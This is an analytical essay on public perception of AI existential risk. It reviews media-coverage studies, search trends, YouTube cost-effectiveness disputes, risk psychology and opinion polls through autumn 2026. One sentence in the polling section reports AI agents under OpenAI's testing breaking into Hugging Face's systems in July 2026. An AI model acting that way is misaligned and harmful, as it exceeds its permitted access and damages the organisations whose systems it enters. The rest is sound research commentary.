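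One fear on the list was that humans would lose control of powerful AI, with Skynet given as an example. The workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. But as a share of articles about AI, such mentions had become more than three times as common as in the 1980s. A 2009 article reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit some research, and a 2015 article explained why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried.

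The list had two boxes for the Singularity. Workers ticked one if a paragraph said the Singularity would bring benefits such as immortality, and the other if it said machines would replace or kill people. An article about Kurzweil's hopes and one about Yudkowsky's fears would therefore count on opposite sides, even if both used the word "Singularity".

The figures for loss of control are rough, partly because a paragraph counted if just one worker ticked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI. About a fifth of the paragraphs it counted did not express that fear, but requiring two ticks would have missed about two in five of those that did. A steady error rate would not create a rising trend, but there were so few mentions a year that a handful of mistakes could exaggerate one.

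The rise in coverage also began too early to be credited to the best-known advocates. Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009, nearly five years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they note that neural networks had recently improved and that a front-page story had covered a meeting of AI scientists at Asilomar in California. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

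Fast and Horvitz used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. To test this, they trained a program to recognise fear of losing control, ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. But Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public either, and they may have been discussing the same news.

### News coverage after ChatGPT

More recent studies cover many more outlets and use language models to read the articles. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, about two-thirds of the total, and to summarise any harms. A language model then sorted the harms into the categories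 of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks.

Social, economic and environmental harms were the largest category overall. They also came first in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI. Loss of control did not come first in either group. The researchers could download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so the results describe free news better than the subscription papers that officials may read.

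British newspapers may be less divided. When Roe and Perkins examined British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023, they found no evidence of strong polarisation. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study that did find differences, with right-leaning British outlets stressing economics and national security and left-leaning ones stressing discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins's finding is mildly encouraging for advocates who want support from every party, although the articles may differ more than their headlines.

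*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined the lessons in 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models summed up each article's lesson in a sentence and then in two or three keywords. The lessons in North American articles were unusually likely to be about scepticism, risk, greed and bias, and less likely to be about progress or cooperation.

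The negative tone of North American articles about AI does not show that warnings about AI had reached journalists there, because their articles on other subjects were more negative still. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33 per cent of AI articles in North America were negative, compared with between 13 and 15 per cent in the other three regions. They also examined 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident, as stories about Air India did. They estimated that 41 per cent of the North American articles in this group were negative.

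In a second test, North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone. This result is harder to interpret because describing a dangerous machine makes an article negative, so adjusting for tone may also remove some genuine concern about AI.

The study cannot show how often journalists wrote about extinction, because its category of caution also covers ethics, regulation and ordinary harm. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study that does treat existential risk separately, as one of four narratives in AI news. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions the possibility of rogue superintelligence. It gave no count, and the articles in both large studies were published before MIRI's book.

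### What people searched for

Searching for a phrase shows at least some curiosity about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" between August 2021 and September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" rose over the period but stayed very low. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and soon fell back. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" were far more common, and peaked when news broke of people who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots: a man in Belgium, a 14-year-old boy in Florida and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old boy in California. Raine's case, reported in August 2025, produced by far the most interest.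 Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that warnings about extinction have not made the public more interested in regulating AI. The timing supports them, but the comparison between search terms is less clear. Google Trends reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, not as a number of people, so one very large spike can make other searches look negligible. "AI extinction" is also an odd phrase to search for. Someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have looked up Geoffrey Hinton or asked whether AI would kill us, and neither search would count. Many people who searched for "AI suicide" may have wanted to know what had happened to a particular boy, without having any view on policy.

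The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI, and the paper argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Readers therefore have reason to check the chart, and anyone can do so. Its data end in the month MIRI's book was published, so they cannot show whether the book or the AI incidents of summer 2026 led more people to look up the subject.

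### A bestseller and millions of views

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI. Audible and *The New Yorker* also put it on their lists of the year's best books. A place on a weekly list shows that a book sold well compared with other books that week, but doesn't show how many copies it sold. Pre-orders usually count towards first-week sales, so a few thousand committed supporters can move a book much higher on the list.

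The interviews probably reached more people than the book. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on programmes with large audiences, including ones hosted by Ezra Klein, Sam Harris and the science broadcaster Hank Green. MIRI says that these appearances received millions of views. The figure is plausible, but it includes repeat viewers and people who left after a minute.

MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned, and accepted the loss because it wanted to raise an alarm. Its staff thought strangers and friends had become more aware of the issue, but said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. They hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked.

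### The price of a minute's attention

YouTube channels are easier to compare because their view counts are public and some creators share how long people watch. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to estimate how much attention donors get for their money. Chen works at Manifund, which helps fund such videos, so he had an interest in the answer.

They first estimate the minutes people spend watching a channel, by multiplying the number of views by the length of each video and by the share of it that a typical viewer watches. Where creators did not supply their own data, they assumed a share of 33 per cent. They then multiply the minutes by three weights:

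- *Audience* is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for someone with more influence or more useful skills. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- *Fidelity* measures how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, scores 1.
- *Message* runs from 1, for exactly what the person doing the sum wants people to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

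Finally, they divide by the cost, including a fair wage for unpaid work, after subtracting any income from advertising.

For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $1 million over ten years, which is 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles an audience weight of 12. With the other weights all set to 1, that makes 379 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar.

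Miles then corrected the figures in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the same study as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. YouTube's own records showed 46.4 million minutes for his channel. He had also appeared in videos for Computerphile, a larger channel, and those brought his estimated total to 143.7 million. And he thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. The result depends heavily on which of these figures one accepts:

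| Assumptions for Miles's videos | Minutes watched | Cost | Audience weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Original estimate, lower audience weight | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| YouTube's figure for his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile videos added | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
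| Computerphile added, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |

The highest figure is an overestimate because it leaves out Miles's unpaid work and whatever Computerphile spent making its videos. But even the more defensible rows differ more than tenfold.

The audience weight of 12 is hard to justify as a measure of public reach. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had found most of these people at Mox, a venue linked to Manifund, and at a regular social event, and he admitted that this probably favoured people in San Francisco and people already interested in AI safety. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes videos on the subject, pointed out that Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber, so people in the field would remember him. The weight, which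 counts a programmer as twelve ordinary people, makes more sense for recruiting researchers than for informing voters.

Trazzi disputed his own scores too. He said the study had understated the viewing time of his TikTok clips roughly tenfold, and that, using Abramovitch's cost figure, they got about 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave the clips a combined weight of 0.1 because he thought people scroll through TikTok without paying much attention and short clips explain little. Trazzi answered that his audience was mostly over 35 and that most of the viewing time came from clips lasting several minutes. He arrived at a weight of 1, which gives 160 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 16.

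A third dispute was over counting minutes watched. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217. Miles had 7, and Rational Animations, a well-funded maker of animated films, had 5. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute video. Both points are reasonable, but neither man had data on what viewers did afterwards.

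A successful video buys attention cheaply, and most of these arguments don't change that conclusion. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels earn 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advertisement would earn about 24, even before counting the cost of making it. But their list leaves out most channels that failed to find an audience. It also gives average returns on past spending, which may be much higher than the return on the next dollar. The pitch for Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* includes neither caveat, and advertises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

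### From watching to agreeing

Trazzi (2025) replied to the study in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, arguing that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes, from conversations with both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails.

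Trazzi gives no exact figure for the larger video, and the two videos had different purposes. Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to write, and its viewers may already have been worried. But if Trazzi is right, the video with about 18 times as many views led to less of the one action anyone counted. The larger video may have taught more people something, but the view count doesn't show whether it did. Percy, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out in the discussion that YouTube does not tell creators whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds.

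Some advocates try to fill this gap by multiplying survey results by audience size. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, described one such estimate in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. His organisation's surveys found that, on average, 22 per cent of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of its articles or videos. It applied such rates to its whole audience and estimated that it had converted about 1.8 million people, which implies an audience of roughly eight million. But the audience figures came mostly from newspaper circulation, which the founder admitted might be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article, and those who do may read it less carefully than someone who expects to be questioned about it.

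A careful reader may still disagree with a book, as Clara Collier did with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so sales figures don't show how many readers were convinced.

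## How people form a view of AI risk

By the time SIAI began its work, psychologists had spent more than twenty years studying how people judge danger. Their theories offer competing explanations of why one person takes a warning about superintelligence seriously and another ignores it, and they lead to different advice for advocates. Researchers developed nearly all of these theories by studying other subjects, such as nuclear power, elections and how people memorise words, and have tested only a few on AI.

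### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why some technologies frighten people more than others. In an early study, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes, they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included whether people accept the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Some characteristics tended to go together, and statistical analysis repeatedly reduced them to three factors: dread, unknown risk and the number of people exposed.

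According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, people dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. They find a hazard unfamiliar when they cannot observe or understand it, or when its effects are delayed. A takeover by a superintelligence has nearly all of these features. If this theory is right, people who understand the idea of a takeover will find it frightening and want governments to control the risk.

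However, people can dread an outcome without expecting it. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider fairly unlikely. Someone could likewise tell a pollster that an AI takeover would be terrible without believing that one will happen.

Research on other technologies also suggests that the benefits people see in a technology affect how risky they think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people who consider a technology useful often think it safer. If that holds for AI, each helpful answer from a chatbot makes warnings about AI slightly less convincing, and an advocate who begins with cures for disease may make the danger harder to believe. But this is a correlation, and it could also arise if people first like or dislike a technology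 and then judge both its risks and benefits to match.

Slovic's approach is one of the few that researchers have applied directly to AI. *Perception Gaps* uses it to compare the public with academic AI experts, and *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies it to self-driving cars. The paper on conservatism looks at how dread may widen political differences over AI that performs important tasks. The results may not carry over to views on whether machines will take over the world, because whether to accept a machine for a particular job is a more ordinary question.

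The theory's claim about unfamiliarity has been tested roughly. If people feared AI mainly because it was new, they should have become calmer as they used it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement, although more people had taken up AI tools since the release of ChatGPT. A year is a short time, and the questions were about AI science and scientists, but the result casts doubt on novelty as the only explanation.

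### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues also used ideas from general psychology to try to explain why warnings of extinction did not seem to have made people more interested in regulation.

The first is terror management theory, which starts from the conflict between people's instinct to survive and their knowledge that they will die. *News About Terrorism and Attitudes Toward Countries* describes two defences against the resulting fear. People reminded of death first push the thought out of mind. Later they look for comfort in their self-esteem and their worldview, the beliefs that make life seem meaningful. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it.

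Their second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, as the owner of Kurzweil's lily pond did. Experiments have found this error even among highly educated people who knew about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes *AI 2027* seem unrealistic, because that story depends on machines speeding up their own improvement. If so, people who are good at estimating exponential growth should worry more about AI. A short arithmetic test and a question about AI would be enough to check this, but Trippenbach and colleagues don't report doing so. Kurzweil also doesn't fit the theory well. Few people have thought more about exponential growth, and it persuaded him that the Singularity was near but not that it would end badly.

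People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, a finding known as the self-reference effect. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but no one has experience of tiny machines taking people apart. This could explain why Adam Raine's suicide prompted so many more searches than the statement on extinction did. But the original experiments were about memory, and remembering a story doesn't mean that someone will believe a forecast or write to a politician.

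Finally, people using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Publicity about Raine's death may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. The heuristic gives no clear prediction for a takeover by machines. People have no real case to remember, which should make a takeover seem unlikely, but most can think of a film in which it happens.

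### The hostile robot

Journalists have reinforced the picture of AI from those films. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain before ChatGPT existed. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. About 42 per cent gave a reasonable description of computers doing things that need thought, and 25 per cent mentioned robots, including one person who wrote only "scary robots". But just 14 people mentioned a film, television series or other fiction.

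The survey also presented eight hopes and fears about AI, including the idea that computers might become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44 per cent had come across that idea before and 45 per cent were concerned about it. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true, 16 per cent thought it unlikely, and the rest gave a middling answer. The wording did not mention violence, so those who thought it likely did not necessarily expect machines to attack people, as they do in *The Terminator*.

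People may use images from films without naming the films. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a paper on electronic implants, argues that few people would say they base their beliefs on fiction, but every repetition of a familiar scene makes it easier to recall. If the same is true of AI, asking people whether films influenced them will miss much of the influence.

Vicsek and Pinter used a better method in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026). They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none studying a scientific or technical subject. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Students found the bad future easy to imagine. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, including one who described the worst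 future as "Like the Matrix!"

The students had much less to say about good futures. They hoped for better healthcare or safer work, but gave few details and could rarely think of a film to draw on. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap", and it may be a problem for advocates who want to convey the promise of AI as well as the danger. Three-quarters of the students said they did not like science fiction, so people can know its images without being fans.

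Most of the students did not treat the films as forecasts, but they did reason from them. They thought milder versions of the same problems could be real, such as people losing their sense of purpose or preferring machines to one another. The interviews show how educated young people talk when asked to speculate, but not what these students would believe if they had never seen the films.

In an experiment described in Good Authority, a website on politics, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Half the sample was first asked which science-fiction films they had seen, to bring the films to mind, but this had no overall effect on opposition. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were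 more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had been reminded of the films.

Heavy viewers do not dislike AI in general, however. A University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults in March 2020 found that 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more effort to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of those who did not watch it. People who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction, so neither survey shows that the films changed anyone's mind. Given the results of the weapons experiment, a picture of a Terminator beside an article is unlikely to change most readers' opinions much.

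Fiction might have other effects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The stories were not specifically about AI, but the result suggests that a film could change what people think is justified in response to a danger without changing how likely they think the danger is.

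### Experts who thought the stories misled

Many specialists believe that familiar stories about AI do harm. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related subjects, including literature and the social sciences, in the summer of 2020. They asked which stories about AI were most common, who told them and which were missing. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They thought these stories, along with technology companies' promises that AI would solve everything, distracted people from what AI could actually do. They wanted more stories about everyday uses of AI and about people whom developers rarely consult. One asked how different things might have been if *WALL-E*, with its gentle rubbish-collecting robot, had been the first AI story.

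Several also objected to serious arguments about superintelligence. One said that the thought experiments in books by Bostrom and Tegmark were vivid and easy to talk about, but that this did not mean they described the greatest risk. Almost all regarded superintelligence as a subject for fiction.

Yudkowsky had objected to the motives such films gave machines, whereas most of these scholars thought superintelligent machines were themselves a fantasy. One scholar came closer to Yudkowsky's view, explaining HAL's murders as an "error of specification", because the system ranked the mission above the crew's lives. An advocate could use *2001* to explain the danger of a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

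The interviews are weak evidence about the public. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about popular stories, not the stories themselves, and they did not interview the audience. One scholar also said in 2020 that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do, which is much harder to defend now that people use chatbots for many kinds of work.

### Experts, friends and trust

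People can also adopt a view of AI from someone they trust, without weighing any argument. The social amplification of risk is a theory of how this happens on a large scale. It holds that scientists, journalists, campaigners and ordinary conversation strengthen or weaken the signals about a hazard, so public concern can grow far beyond the harm done so far or stay well below it.

*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applies the theory to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018. The risks that people associated with AI were mostly existential, and these became popular after the last quarter of 2014. The paper attributes this to public statements by experts. The timing fits Stephen Hawking's warning to the BBC and the open letter of January 2015. No AI disaster had happened to cause the change, so the finding is good evidence that the theory explains what people on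 Twitter talked about. It is weaker evidence that the theory explains what they believed, since a user can repeat Hawking's warning to mock it.

Research on elections in the 1940s found that voters were most open to influence from respected people in their own communities, whom researchers call opinion leaders. Trippenbach and colleagues think this may be why logical arguments about extinction have not caught on, and quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that many people "believe what their friends believe". If this holds for AI risk, a famous person's signature matters less than whether someone's colleagues or relatives are worried.

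Both theories make trust important, and AI scientists do not have much of it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than they viewed scientists in general, and were most concerned about unintended consequences. This distrust could hurt or help advocates. A voter who distrusts AI researchers may ignore Geoffrey Hinton's warning, but may also conclude that such people should not be building dangerous machines.

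Distrust of AI does not yet follow party lines as closely as distrust of climate science does. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. But supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A campaign that relies heavily on eminent scientists could therefore make the subject more partisan.

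Some evidence suggests that arguments matter too, at least among specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 63 per cent of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Experts who knew fewer such ideas tended to be more sceptical about the risk. The paper suggests that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism, but the cause could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger.

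### The reasons people give

To learn why people rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with it and why. Its earlier survey had found more Americans agreeing than disagreeing. It recruited participants for the new study through Prolific, an online panel. The 342 who disagreed, about 31 per cent, were younger than the population as a whole, with a median age of 30, and the researchers did not weight them to represent the country.

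Lance Bush sorted respondents' explanations into themes, and David Moss checked the results. One answer could fall under several themes. Bush and Moss counted only what people stated explicitly, so the answer "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

| Reason | Share of the 342 | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or other problems matter more |
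| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe out humanity, though some saw other dangers |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI is not a threat at present |
| Control | 8.8% | People will always control AI, or can regulate it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will be useful, or will do more good than harm |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI lacks the intelligence, feelings or independence to do harm |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from stories |
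| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The statement's wording probably encouraged the most common answer. Agreeing with it meant putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that. Some of them might still support rules for AI. Under-30s were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43 per cent compared with 28), and they often named climate change, which the statement had left out. When Moss posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought the omission had made the statement look right-wing. Another expected that including climate change would annoy the right, as well as people on the left who would think it made climate change seem less important. Neither had evidence, though an experiment comparing the statement with and without climate change would be cheap to run.

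The people who answered "not yet" gave the clearest sign of where the advocates' explanation fails. Many seemed to think AI's present weakness was reason enough not to worry, without saying that it would stay weak or that there would be time to react. They may have underestimated exponential growth, or held the ordinary belief that governments can deal with a problem when it arrives.

Hardly anyone mentioned science fiction, although advocates have long feared that people would dismiss them for sounding like it. One forum reader took this as a reason to worry less about that impression. The reader also thought the study showed that only 23 per cent of people doubted that AI could cause extinction. Moss replied that the figure covered only people who had rejected the statement, and only the reason they chose to give.

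He also warned that people may not know why they hold an opinion. They may have rejected the statement for some other reason and then looked for a sensible explanation. Others may have several reasons, so answering the one they gave will not change their minds. The study is therefore a good guide to the objections advocates will hear, but a poorer guide to what would persuade the people who raise them.

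### Sex, income and feeling powerless

Trippenbach and colleagues use the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, which found that women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than others about AI's negative effects, while optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off. They connect this with a separate finding that wealthier people trust institutions more. They suggest that people for whom society works well see AI as part of a system that serves them, while people with a grievance see it as another thing others are imposing on them.

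This explanation is plausible, but it combines two surveys of different people. It would be stronger if the same people who distrusted institutions also worried about AI, after allowing for income. Some British answers do fit it. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent of people felt unable to influence how AI developed. Some said companies would go ahead whatever anyone thought, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?" Slovic's theory would also predict more fear among people who feel they have no control.

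The British survey gives a reason to doubt that hearing about a takeover makes people anxious. Men were more likely than women to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48 per cent to 39), and people with more education and income were also more likely to have heard it. The later survey found that these same groups were less worried about AI. The two surveys asked different questions several years apart, so the comparison is only suggestive.

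Sex differences also complicate the common theory that people look to others like themselves when forming a view of AI risk. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities study suspected that they do, and regretted that most of those explaining the risk were "nerdy white men". Moss answered that in his organisation's surveys women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulation and of a pause. If people simply copied messengers who resembled them, men would be more worried than women. The messenger may still matter, since women might worry even more if they heard the case from other women. Moss noted that an experiment could settle this fairly easily by giving people the same message from different speakers.

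### Do people dismiss warnings of extinction?

Terror management theory makes the boldest prediction of these theories about the advocates' main message, but its foundations are disputed. *Not so terrifying after all?* describes nearly 40 years of supporting research on how reminders of death change behaviour, but also reports a set of failed attempts to repeat such findings. The theory's predictions about AI are also less specific than Trippenbach and colleagues' argument requires. It predicts that people reminded of death will defend the worldview they already have, so someone who believes in technological progress may dismiss the warning, while someone who already distrusts technology companies may become more hostile to AI.

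Trippenbach and colleagues mention a case that is hard to reconcile with their prediction. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced opinion although it showed mass death. They explain that audiences knew about Hiroshima, and many could remember cities in ruins after the Second World War, so the danger seemed real to them. If they are right, people can accept a message about mass death when it connects with something they know. The obstacle to accepting warnings about AI would then be that the danger is unfamiliar, and advocates would need better examples more than they would need to stop mentioning extinction.

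A fair test would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read that AI might kill everyone, the second that it might permanently take control but leave everyone alive, and the third nothing about AI. Researchers would ask about belief and concern immediately and again some weeks later, because the theory describes both an immediate defence and a delayed one. They would also record who stopped reading. If fear of death makes people dismiss the warning, the first group should stop reading more often than the second or end up less convinced. If the first group instead finished reading as often as the second, became at least as concerned and were still concerned weeks later, that would count against the theory.

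Most of the existing results count against the prediction. After a talk about extinction at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), though these people had chosen to attend. In experiments that the University of Zurich reported in 2025, apocalyptic warnings did not make people less alert to AI's present harms, which is some evidence that readers do not simply ignore the subject. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans ranked extinction last among six themes for moving them to act. They may have ranked it last because they avoid thinking about death, but the ranking cannot distinguish this from other reasons, such as finding extinction unlikely or not seeing what they could do about it.

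## What opinion polls show

By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried AI might threaten humanity, and most wanted companies to slow down, but few voters counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Published figures for what looks like the same fear range from 27 to 76 per cent, largely because pollsters word the question differently and add different answers together. Few polls have asked the same question more than once, so it is much easier to tell what Americans thought in a given week than whether advocates had changed anyone's mind.

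### The first baselines

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans about AI before chatbots were widely used. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the survey's results, published in 2019, as evidence that people thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and did not rank AI's risks high among society's problems.

Advocates had a more encouraging result in July 2023, two months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. YouGov polled American voters on the statement for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, and 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Seventy-six per cent also believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86 per cent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

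These questions are easy to say yes to. Almost anything could happen "eventually", so a voter who put the chance at one in a thousand could honestly agree. Voters can also call something a global priority without committing to give up anything for it, and people tend to agree with statements in polls. The results therefore don't reliably show that most voters expected a catastrophe, but they are good evidence that most did not find the idea absurd, which had not been obvious in the years when SIAI's supporters were embarrassed to give its full name.

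In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) tried to be more exact. Its poll of 2,444 American adults asked separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50, and about which threats to human existence were most likely. A question with no time limit groups people who fear extinction in the next decade with people thinking of a distant century, although only the first group has much reason to want a law this year.

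### Worry without priority

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey is the best evidence from outside the United States. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent were concerned about losing control of AI, and only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Some of those who chose unemployment may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI, so the ranking probably understates how much AI matters to them. Still, it is hard to find a large group of voters who put controlling superintelligence first.

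The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, asking the same people about the risk of extinction from AI and about their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

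If those figures are right, only about 2 in every 100 voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7 per cent of the 27 who expected extinction. About 4 of the other 73 named AI, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Allowing for rounding, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than the rest to treat it as a leading political issue.

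Jain's title slightly overstates the case, since a voter who ranks AI third among her concerns does care about it. Some of the 27 per cent may have given a casual answer to a strange question, or may expect extinction long after the next election. Whatever the reason, advocates who persuade people that extinction is likely cannot assume that those people will vote on the issue.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. From 21 to 24 August, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 American adults for Reuters and asked them to choose the most important problem facing the country. Twenty-two per cent chose the economy, unemployment and jobs, 13 per cent threats to democracy, and 11 per cent corruption. The list of 14 problems did not include AI, so anyone who saw it as a separate problem had to choose "other". Only 7 per cent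 did so, for all unlisted problems combined. People often pick from the listed answers, so the 7 per cent figure is less useful as a measure of how important the public considers AI.

Voters may care more about AI when the computers that run it are near their homes. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres, the large buildings that house these computers, and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community. Opposition was strongest in rural areas. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* describes communities worried about electricity bills, water, noise, land and tax breaks for the operators, all of which people can object to without having any view on superintelligence.

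### The polls of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also backed a slowdown. Pollsters ran several surveys over the next five weeks.

Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk.

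The poll also asked about the executives' motives. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful. Respondents who thought the executives were sincere did not necessarily trust them to run their companies safely.

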